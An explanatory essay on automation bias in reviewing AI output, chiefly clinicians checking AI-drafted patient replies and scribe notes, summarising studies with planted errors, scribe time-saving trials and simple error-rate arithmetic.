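A doctor can accept a whole note with one click, but she has to type to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work on 2,784 online workers. The workers looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether a figure labelled as the AI's was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

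The workers who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and a fuller analysis showed no clear difference. The extra effort therefore made people more accepting without making them less accurate. In medicine this could still be harmful, because missing a wrong dose usually matters much more than changing a sentence that was fine.

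The experiment measured reliance rather than trust. Some workers may have doubted a figure but left it unchanged because they didn't want to look for the right one.

Beck and colleagues had also asked 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, although sceptics raised more false alarms. This is a correlation, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a clinic that has its keenest staff test a new AI scribe may be choosing the people least likely to notice its mistakes.

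Professionals may behave differently from online workers, who have little stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. But the clinicians who accepted wrong electrocardiogram readings had both expertise and a real stake in the result, so having both doesn't always prevent automation bias.

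### A run of good drafts

The best reason to trust a tool is that its earlier drafts were good, though a short run of good drafts is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a figure from the research on clinical notes discussed later. Suppose also that errors in different drafts are independent and that the user spots every one. The chance of reading *n* drafts without meeting a serious error is then

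(1 − 0.053)ⁿ

About 34% of new users would see no serious error in their first 20 drafts, and might conclude that the tool doesn't make serious errors. A user would have to read 56 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If a tool made serious errors in 14% of its drafts, a user would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 drafts. A clean run of that length is therefore good evidence that a tool isn't very bad, but the user can't tell from it whether the tool is excellent or makes a serious error in one draft in ten.

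Both assumptions are generous. If the user notices only half of the serious errors, the chance that all 20 drafts look clean to her rises to 58%, and she must read 112 drafts to have a 95% chance of noticing a serious error. A less careful reader therefore gets a better impression of the tool, and so has less reason to start reading carefully.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because some doctors' visits are harder to record than others. Suppose half of doctors have simple visits, with serious errors in 1% of drafts, and the other half have complicated visits, with serious errors in 9.6%. The average is still 5.3%, but the share of doctors who see 20 clean drafts rises from 34% to 48%. Most of these doctors are right to trust the tool for their own visits, but they shouldn't assume it will do as well in a colleague's clinic.

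What users conclude from a run of good drafts may differ from what this arithmetic justifies. Beck and colleagues varied whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, and found no difference in how people handled the next seven. Three figures may be too few to form an impression. The same paper cites earlier research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. It also cites evidence that people turn against algorithms after seeing them fail, even when the algorithms outperform humans. If both effects occur with drafting tools, trust could depend a good deal on how early the first serious error comes.

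### What experience teaches

Over months of use, people learn about the tool, but they may also change how they work. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, summarise a survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't establish that trust makes people think less critically, because the workers described their own thinking and the relationship is a correlation at one point in time. People may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

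Riva and colleagues also describe an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks in which using the agents raised trust more among less skilled workers than among more skilled ones. Trust may therefore grow most among the people least able to check the output, though the evaluation did not test whether their trust was misplaced.

The best evidence on long-term use comes from patent law. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned lawyers to work with or without an AI drafting tool. The details below come from *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). The researchers followed 133 lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, and 91 completed every stage. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

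The tool improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical draft written with AI was better than about 63% of those written without it after ten days, and about 65% after 90. Professionals produced these finished drafts on a task much like their usual work, so the gain is real, and it lasted. Junior lawyers benefited more than senior ones.

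At the end of an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, all the lawyers marked up existing drafts without AI. Everyone who uses a drafting tool has to do similar work, finding the faults in a draft they didn't write. According to a Korean summary of the research, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), senior lawyers who had been using the AI tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, and their scores became more spread out.

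The junior lawyers had the most reason to be pleased with their drafts, but three months of using the tool had not made them better at reviewing a draft. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor drew on the research to warn young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

The warning is plausible, but unaided test scores measure people's competence and can't show whether they misjudge it. The result for junior lawyers is also very uncertain. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, and seven of those had worked without AI. A simple comparison of groups that small has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the tool could have considerably helped or harmed their reviewing. Google provided the tool and paid for the experiment, and six of the seven researchers work there.

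The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a plan to ask the lawyers how much they thought the tool had improved their work. Comparing their answers with the blinded ratings would help to test the warning.

### When more trust is justified

A professional who reads every draft as suspiciously as the first will waste time if the tool is good, and may make some drafts worse. Even the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' experiment gained from following the AI. With written explanations, they did 13.4 points better on the ten moles the AI got right and 21.1 points worse on the two it got wrong, an average gain of about 7.7 points. If they had behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, following it would still have raised their average score as long as it was right more than about 61% of the time. But the average treats both kinds of error equally,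 and missing a melanoma is worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

How much users should trust a draft also depends on how good they are at the task. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI. When the AI is better, some of the person's corrections are likely to be mistakes.

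If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, about one draft a day needs an important correction. If the rate fell to 1%, about one a week would, and she could reasonably spend less time on each note while still checking the medicines and anything else that could cause serious harm.

But she needs evidence that the rate has fallen. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, she would have to check about 300 drafts in a row properly, which is three weeks of notes, and find no serious errors. Even then, the evidence would apply only to the kinds of visit she had checked, and an update to the tool could make it out of date.

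## Which errors clinicians miss when they review AI output

Checking 300 drafts is useful only if the doctor can find the errors in them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that human review of AI output depends on effective and consistent reviewers, and people aren't always either. Replies to patients' messages are a good way to test whether doctors can find errors, because the doctor can compare the draft with what the patient wrote.

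### Four errors in 18 drafted replies

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a planted error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were:

- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
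- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each error, and only five picked up the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average.

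Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error, so at least 20% must have edited each flawed draft without correcting it. A hospital that looked only at edit rates would have counted these doctors as careful reviewers.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, a doctor could reasonably call the set accurate on the whole, but calling it safe is harder to defend. The questions were about the drafts, so we can't tell from the answers how confident the doctors were in the replies they sent.

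With only 20 doctors, the observed miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. All the doctors worked for one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area. They may have taken less care than usual because no real patient could be harmed. But 22% of the drafts had a planted error, and doctors may be less alert with a real inbox if serious errors are rarer there. Biro and colleagues suspect that the long stretches of good drafts made the doctors less vigilant.

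A more basic problem is that no group of doctors answered the messages without AI. A doctor who didn't correct the stomach-bug reply may have trusted the draft too much, or she may have reached the same wrong diagnosis herself from the child's symptoms. The experiment therefore shows that review is a weak safeguard against these four errors, but not how many of them doctors would have made on their own.

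### How drafts change what doctors write

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, compared doctors' replies with and without a draft. They gave six radiation oncologists a total of 100 questions from invented cancer patients. The oncologists first wrote replies as they normally would, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they would have been willing to send them.

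The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two physicians classified the content of the replies. Compared with the oncologists' own replies, the drafts had more education, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things got worse. They less often included instructions to come in or an account of what the doctor would do next. The edited drafts had much the same mix of content as the unedited ones, and differed clearly from the oncologists' own replies.

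Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may adopt the model's assessment rather than use the draft to express their own. Time pressure is a more innocent explanation for some of the change. An oncologist who writes 34 words may have no time to add self-care advice but be glad to find it in the draft. Time pressure explains the missing instructions less well, since telling a patient to come in takes one sentence. But the researchers compared the content of replies, which can't show which version would have been better for the patient.

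The drafts also made the oncologists' replies more alike. Agreement on clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a benefit if the draft is good, because a patient's advice will depend less on which doctor answers. But doctors who would have answered differently may all send the same mistake if the draft is wrong.

The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the 156 drafts they reviewed posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and that one posed a risk of death. Most of these drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was, an error that also appeared twice in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* also reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits. These figures come from the same doctors who edited the drafts, so they include only the dangers those doctors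 noticed.

### What happens in working inboxes

Most other research on messages assesses the quality of drafts, not whether clinicians catch the bad ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, all from the United States. Raters generally considered the drafts about as accurate and complete as clinicians' own replies, and more empathetic. Drafts did worse on complicated questions and sometimes contained hallucinations.

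Those ratings are of unedited drafts, but the review also describes a study of finished replies. Tailor and colleagues had 13 retina specialists answer questions like those their patients ask. AI drafts that a specialist had edited scored higher for quality than answers written by specialists alone or by AI alone. The specialists reported that editing took less time than writing.

In real clinics, doctors could ignore a draft and start with a blank reply, and they usually did. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%, though in one it later reached 36%, after nurses had joined. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The option to ignore drafts gives patients some protection that was missing from Biro and colleagues' experiment, where the doctors' task was to edit what they were given. Patients would be better protected if clinicians could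 tell which drafts to ignore, and there is a little evidence that they can. Hong and colleagues found a strong correlation between doctors' decisions to use a draft and automatic measures of its quality, but they had only 42 messages.

Use of AI drafts isn't low everywhere. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, report that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft 58% of the time. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft typically kept about 86% of it. They wrote faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so total time hardly changed.

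In several of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians felt less burdened, but the pilots that timed replies found no significant time savings. In one of those pilots, doctors spent longer reading. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which reviewing the drafts may offset. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports inconsistent time savings.

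Longer reading time is not necessarily bad for safety, since a doctor who saves a lot of time may have stopped checking. But Biro and colleagues' paper appeared too late for Hu and colleagues' review. None of the 23 studies in the review measured how many of a draft's errors clinicians caught, and none involved the patients who received the replies.

### Did the Dartmouth study find more editing or less?

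Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves, and that adapting the AI can reduce editing by 26%. The study's conference paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), measured neither directly, because no clinician edited a draft and nobody timed any editing.

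The researchers collected 146,000 conversations, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply, and used nearly all of them for training. To evaluate the drafts, they used 700 replies. Clinicians had sent 300 of these to real patients, and paid clinicians wrote the other 400 for the study, with time to be thorough. A language model then compared each draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, to estimate what a clinician would have to add and delete.

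If a draft has *d* sentences, the clinician's reply has *r*, and *m* of them match, the resulting score is roughly

2*m* / (*d* + *r*)

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues describe as a 25–26% reduction in clinician edits. But the formula measures this reduction against a useless draft, where the clinician has to delete every sentence and write the whole reply, rather than against having no draft.

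The difference is large. Suppose the clinician wants to send five sentences, and the draft has ten, two of which match. The score is 4/15, or 27%, close to the best result in the study. To use the draft, she must delete eight sentences and write three, whereas from a blank page she would write five. Even ignoring the time she spends reading it, the draft saves her work only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one.

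A 26% reduction in edits may save useful time, because deleting is usually easy, but fixing a draft could still take longer than writing a reply. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues estimate they save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that a draft needing changes to 75% of its text could take longer than starting again. According to Dartmouth, the team has not yet studied editing time.

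The scores depended heavily on which replies the researchers used for comparison. The 25–26% comes from 100 partly synthetic messages that paid clinicians answered. No method averaged more than 15% against replies that clinicians had actually sent. But one clinician's reply scored only 24% when the researchers used it as the draft for another clinician, so these low scores don't mean that the drafts were wrong.

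In the study, models without any special adaptation assessed the patient's condition in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and recommended tests or treatment in 82%, compared with 19%. The models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, while clinicians asked in 36% of replies.

That last comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the 36% is an average over very different sets of replies. The paid clinicians had a separate box to fill in for each kind of content, and asked about symptoms in 23% of one set and 79% of the other. Clinicians asked about symptoms in only 5% of the replies they actually sent to patients. A draft with no questions may therefore be worse than a careful reply but not much worse than a typical one. The researchers' best training method substantially raised the share of drafts with symptom questions, to 29%.

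### When the AI's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026, *NEJM AI*) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that had both a comparison group, which Biro and colleagues lacked, and planted errors, which Chen and colleagues did not use. The 44 physicians diagnosed cases rather than editing messages, and all had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

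Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first choice of diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 points, with a plausible range of roughly 8 to 20. That difference is averaged over six cases, including three on which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 23 points lower on the other three, before adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone read the advice.

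The trial shows that 20 hours of training, including practice in being critical, did not make the physicians safe from bad advice. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because all of them had taken the course and they might have done worse without it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, which is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias. To show that physicians gave the advice too much weight because it came from a computer, Qazi and colleagues would have needed another group who received the same errors from a different source, such as a colleague or a textbook. It is also sensible to give some weight to a source that is usually right, even though this means sometimes following it when it is wrong.

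The objection matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since the patient is misdiagnosed either way. If doctors defer to computers in particular, reminding them that computers make mistakes might help. If any plausible wrong answer would have misled them, a hospital would probably do better to reduce the number of wrong answers, or to have doctors commit to their own view before they see the AI's.

The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. In a separate trial by Qazi's team with 58 physicians, those using GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those without it, according to LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore. We can't directly compare scores between the two trials, but a gain of 28 points suggests that a physician might do better with AI than without it, even if its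 advice is sometimes wrong.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

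These figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without a suggestion, so part of each drop may come from good suggestions raising accuracy rather than bad ones lowering it. But the difference between novices and experts is striking, and so is the experts' accuracy after a wrong suggestion, which was below 50%. These radiologists had a lot of accuracy to lose, unlike the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study.

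### Why missing content is harder to spot

Review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn clinical speech into notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those figures are comparable, reviewers let through about an eighth of the errors, whereas the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study let through two thirds.

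The kind of error may explain some of the difference. Speech recognition often produces the wrong word, which tends to look odd in its sentence, so the reader can notice it without looking for it. A false but fluent statement is harder to catch, though it still gives the reader something to check.

When an AI-drafted reply leaves something out, nothing on the page prompts the clinician to look for it. To find the omission, she has to work out for herself what the reply should contain, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. *For the record* notes that omissions could be particularly hard to identify for this reason in simulations with AI-generated notes.

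Omissions in a draft are harder to notice when the missing information isn't in the patient's message. If the message mentions a swollen calf that the draft ignores, the doctor can find the gap by rereading the message. If the draft overlooks a kidney problem recorded two years ago, she has to remember it or open the patient's record. Sometimes the information is in neither place, and she has to ask the patient for it. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The draft told her that the medication might require some adjustment to her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant, a question that the advice about diet would not have prompted.

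A reply can also be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. The draft about the sick child gave generic information on stomach viruses, which might be good advice for a child who has one. A doctor who checked the draft sentence by sentence could have approved every sentence. To catch the error, she had to go back to the child's symptoms and consider what else might cause them, which a doctor is less likely to do when a plausible explanation is already on the screen. A doctor who sends this reply makes a commission error by accepting the wrong explanation and an omission error by failing to add that the child needs urgent care.

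However, Biro and colleagues' results don't show that doctors miss omissions more often than false statements. At least 13 of the 20 doctors also missed the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice. Four errors are far too few to compare one kind with another, and each requires different knowledge to catch. A doctor who hasn't kept up with vaccination guidance can't correct outdated advice, however carefully she reads. The best experimental support for that difference is still Skitka's finding that explaining the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors.

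### How many errors reach the patient

The number of flawed replies that patients receive depends on the tool as well as the doctor:

Surviving error rate = draft error rate × miss rate

Suppose 4% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error and the doctor misses two thirds of those errors, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment. About 2.7% of the replies she sends are flawed. If her clinic switches to a tool with serious errors in only 1% of drafts, and she becomes so used to good drafts that she misses 90% of the errors, 0.9% of her replies are flawed. The tools' error rates and the 90% are invented.

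| Out of 1,000 drafts | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 40 | 10 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 13 | 1 |
| Errors that reach the patient | 27 | 9 |

The clinician has become much less vigilant, but only a third as many of these errors reach her patients. Even if she stopped reading the drafts, ten flawed replies would reach patients, compared with 27 before. A researcher who measured only her miss rate would conclude that the new tool had made things worse.

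But if the new tool made serious errors in 3% of drafts rather than 1%, a rise in the miss rate from 67% to 89% would cancel this smaller improvement. A clinic deciding whether to use drafts at all should compare the errors that remain after review with the errors its doctors make when they write their own replies, which none of these experiments with planted errors measured.

The doctor can't judge either tool accurately from the errors she notices. With the older tool, she notices 13 errors and misses 27, so there are about three times as many as she knows of. With the better tool, she notices one and misses nine. She is right that the drafts have improved, but she'll probably overestimate how much. The number of serious errors she notices has fallen by a factor of 13, while the number reaching her patients has fallen by only two thirds.

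The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. Suppose the original 4% consists of 3% with false statements, of which she misses half, and 1% with missing content, of which she misses 90%. That leaves 1.5% and 0.9%, or 2.4% in total. If developers then cut false statements to 0.5% but don't reduce missing content, the total falls to 1.15%, and nearly four fifths of it is missing content. She would send fewer flawed replies, but most of the flaws would be ones she is bad at noticing.

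Review also catches fewer errors per hour as drafts improve. At 30 seconds per draft, reading 1,000 takes a little over eight hours. In that time, a doctor catches an error about every 38 minutes with the older tool, but only one in total with the better tool. The review could still be worthwhile if that error would have killed someone, but the low yield is a reason to consider automatic checks that could direct the doctor to the riskiest drafts.

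Drafts seem to have improved. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 patient messages without knowing where the drafts came from. Those from Epic, whose record system many hospitals use, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these would need less editing. But Cao and colleagues did not establish whether the better drafts were safe, or test how many errors clinicians would miss in them, which we would need to know for the second half of the formula.

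### Does the skill of checking wear away?

If the miss rate has risen only because the doctor pays less attention, she could lower it again by paying more, for example after a warning about a faulty update. It would be more serious if she gradually lost the ability to recognise a bad reply.

The best-known evidence for this worry comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Riva and colleagues describe an observational study at several centres that compared adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely in others. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

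This is worrying, but the study's design can't establish that using AI caused the drop. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier patients, or the clinics may have changed in some other way. The AI was also a detection system, not a generative one, and spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from noticing that a message should have mentioned a blood clot. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they checked its output.

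Other research on working without the tool gives mixed results. Riva and colleagues cite experiments in which 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. They may have lost motivation rather than skill, since people are unlikely to forget arithmetic in ten minutes. By contrast, customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant kept part of their productivity gains when the system went down.

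In the patent-law experiment, which is more relevant to this question, senior lawyers who had used the AI tool were better at finding faults in a draft than those who hadn't. Using AI evidently doesn't always weaken the ability to check drafts. The result for junior lawyers was too uncertain to show whether the same is true of them.

A direct test for clinicians would be to give them drafts with planted errors before they adopt a tool and again a year later, and to compare them with a group who keep writing their own replies. The test should include trainees. Riva and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it, and a young doctor who has answered patients only by editing drafts may have had little practice in deciding what a reply should contain, a skill she would need to notice what a draft leaves out.

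## Clinical notes: what doctors report and what measurement finds

Electronic record systems log how long doctors spend on their notes, so researchers can compare the time a doctor thinks an AI scribe saves her with the time it actually saves. The logs don't show whether a note is accurate and complete, so findings about note quality depend much more on who judges the notes.

### Time saved and time doctors think they saved

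At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 310 physicians chose to start using an AI scribe in the winter of 2024–25. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares their impressions with logs of their documentation time. Of the 252 who answered a survey about three months later, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced that time. They were right on average, as logged time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour of clinic.

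But the physicians who reported the largest savings had not clearly saved the most time. The odds ratio was 0.975 for each extra minute of documentation (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01). A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship, and a ratio well below 1 would mean that physicians who saved less time tended to report smaller savings. In the researchers' model, a physician whose documentation time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe reduced it significantly, compared with only 43% for a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

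The physicians' impressions may still have had some value. If the true odds ratio were 0.94, at the edge of the interval, a saving of 20 minutes would multiply the odds of a more favourable answer by about 3.4. Documentation time also varies for reasons unrelated to the scribe, such as sicker patients, which makes any real relationship harder to detect. But a hospital could not have used the survey to identify which physicians were saving time.

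One likely explanation is that physicians mistake less effort for less time. A doctor with a scribe no longer has to remember the whole visit until she can write it down, so the work may feel quicker even if she spends as long on the note.

The UCSF study had no comparison group, so the scribe may not have caused the whole 4.9-minute drop. Documentation time per scheduled hour was half a minute lower for every additional 10% of visits in which physicians used the scribe. They used it in 58.7% of visits on average, which would explain about 2.9 minutes of the drop if the relationship is causal. Physicians who had been slow at documentation gained the most.

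In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (*JAMA*, April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, including UCSF, and compared the 1,809 who received a scribe with the rest. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than the others, a reduction of about 10%, or one minute per patient for a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time.

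The drop at UCSF comes to 39 minutes per eight hours, more than twice the 16-minute average. But that average includes everyone who received a scribe, even people who hardly used it. Clinicians who used theirs in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, close to the 23 minutes that saving 2.9 minutes an hour would give over eight hours.

Part of the 16 minutes came from a rise in documentation time among clinicians without a scribe. A doctor can't notice this kind of saving, because she doesn't know how long her notes would have taken without the tool. She could therefore underestimate the time she has saved as well as overestimate it.

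At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so randomized trials are better evidence. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the scribe Nabla or usual practice. Compared with usual practice, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX difference could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger.

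*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial across clinics in two states. All 66 practitioners received an AI scribe, with start dates assigned at random. Time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes.

| Setting | Comparison | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 310 physicians | Same physicians before and after | −39 minutes per eight scheduled hours (−22%) |
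| Five health systems, 8,581 clinicians | Clinicians with and without a scribe, over time | −16 minutes per eight scheduled hours (−10%) |
| UCLA, Nabla | Random assignment | −9.5% |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Random assignment | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Two states, 66 practitioners | Random starting date | −22 minutes a day |

Time savings outside working hours are less certain. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* reports that clinicians in a randomised trial at another health system spent 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change in after-hours work on the record system. In the 66-practitioner trial, this work fell by half an hour a day, but the reduction was no longer significant after the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

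The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot by Morey and colleagues in an emergency department where some doctors already had human scribes. With an AI scribe, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

### Lower burnout without much extra time

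Scribes seem to make doctors' work less draining, which is some of the best evidence in their favour. In the UCLA trial, burnout, workload and exhaustion scores improved with both scribes relative to usual practice, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. DAX had no clear effect on time, but scores improved at least as much with it as with Nabla. This fits the idea that scribes help partly by making documentation less tiring rather than quicker.

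The 66-practitioner trial had similar results. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Afshar and Baumann report that the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Nearly all of the ten practitioners they interviewed afterwards said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the scribe.

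Surveys without random assignment have found even larger benefits. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, according to HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout*. Clinicians who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the later survey, so the randomised trials give a more reliable estimate of the benefit.

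Doctors in all these studies knew whether they had a scribe, and their hopes for it may have improved their scores. But self-report is a sensible way to measure exhaustion, because exhaustion is a feeling.

Patients may benefit too. Afshar and Baumann report interviews in which 20 patients described clinicians as more attentive and notes as more readable. Only 54 of the 856 patients invited expressed interest, so these 20 may have had unusually strong or favourable opinions.

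### Doctors' ratings of their own drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes the short form on which they rated some of its drafts before correction. The form asks whether a draft:

- includes something from the visit that is wrong or that the AI attributed to the wrong person
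- leaves out something the doctor would have included without AI
- contains a hallucination
- includes or omits something that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group

For each problem, the physician rates the harm it could cause if nobody corrects it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds, so a busy clinic could use the form.

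The physicians rated 356 drafts and found at least one serious error, meaning one rated 4 or 5, in 5.3% of them. The earlier estimate of how many good drafts a doctor might see in a row uses this rate. One of the drafts with a serious error told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

Missing content was the most common problem, in 18% of drafts, followed by hallucinations in 11.5%. But the physicians rated only seven of the 64 cases of missing content as serious, compared with nine of the 41 hallucinations. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the most common problem is not necessarily the most dangerous.

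Taylor also combines the ratings into a quality score:

Quality score = the sum, over the four kinds of problem, of (1 − 0.2 × severity)

The median draft scored 4, the highest possible score. But the scoring makes dangerous drafts look fairly good, since a draft with one hallucination of the highest severity and no other problem still scores 3. A hospital that used the form would do better to count serious errors than to track the average score.

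The physicians could report only the problems they noticed. If they missed half of the serious errors, nearly 11% of drafts would actually contain one. But the form asked about each kind of problem directly, so the physicians may have looked harder than they normally would.

The physicians may also have rated an unrepresentative set of drafts. They had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the researchers had asked for.

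In Taylor's separate data on 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

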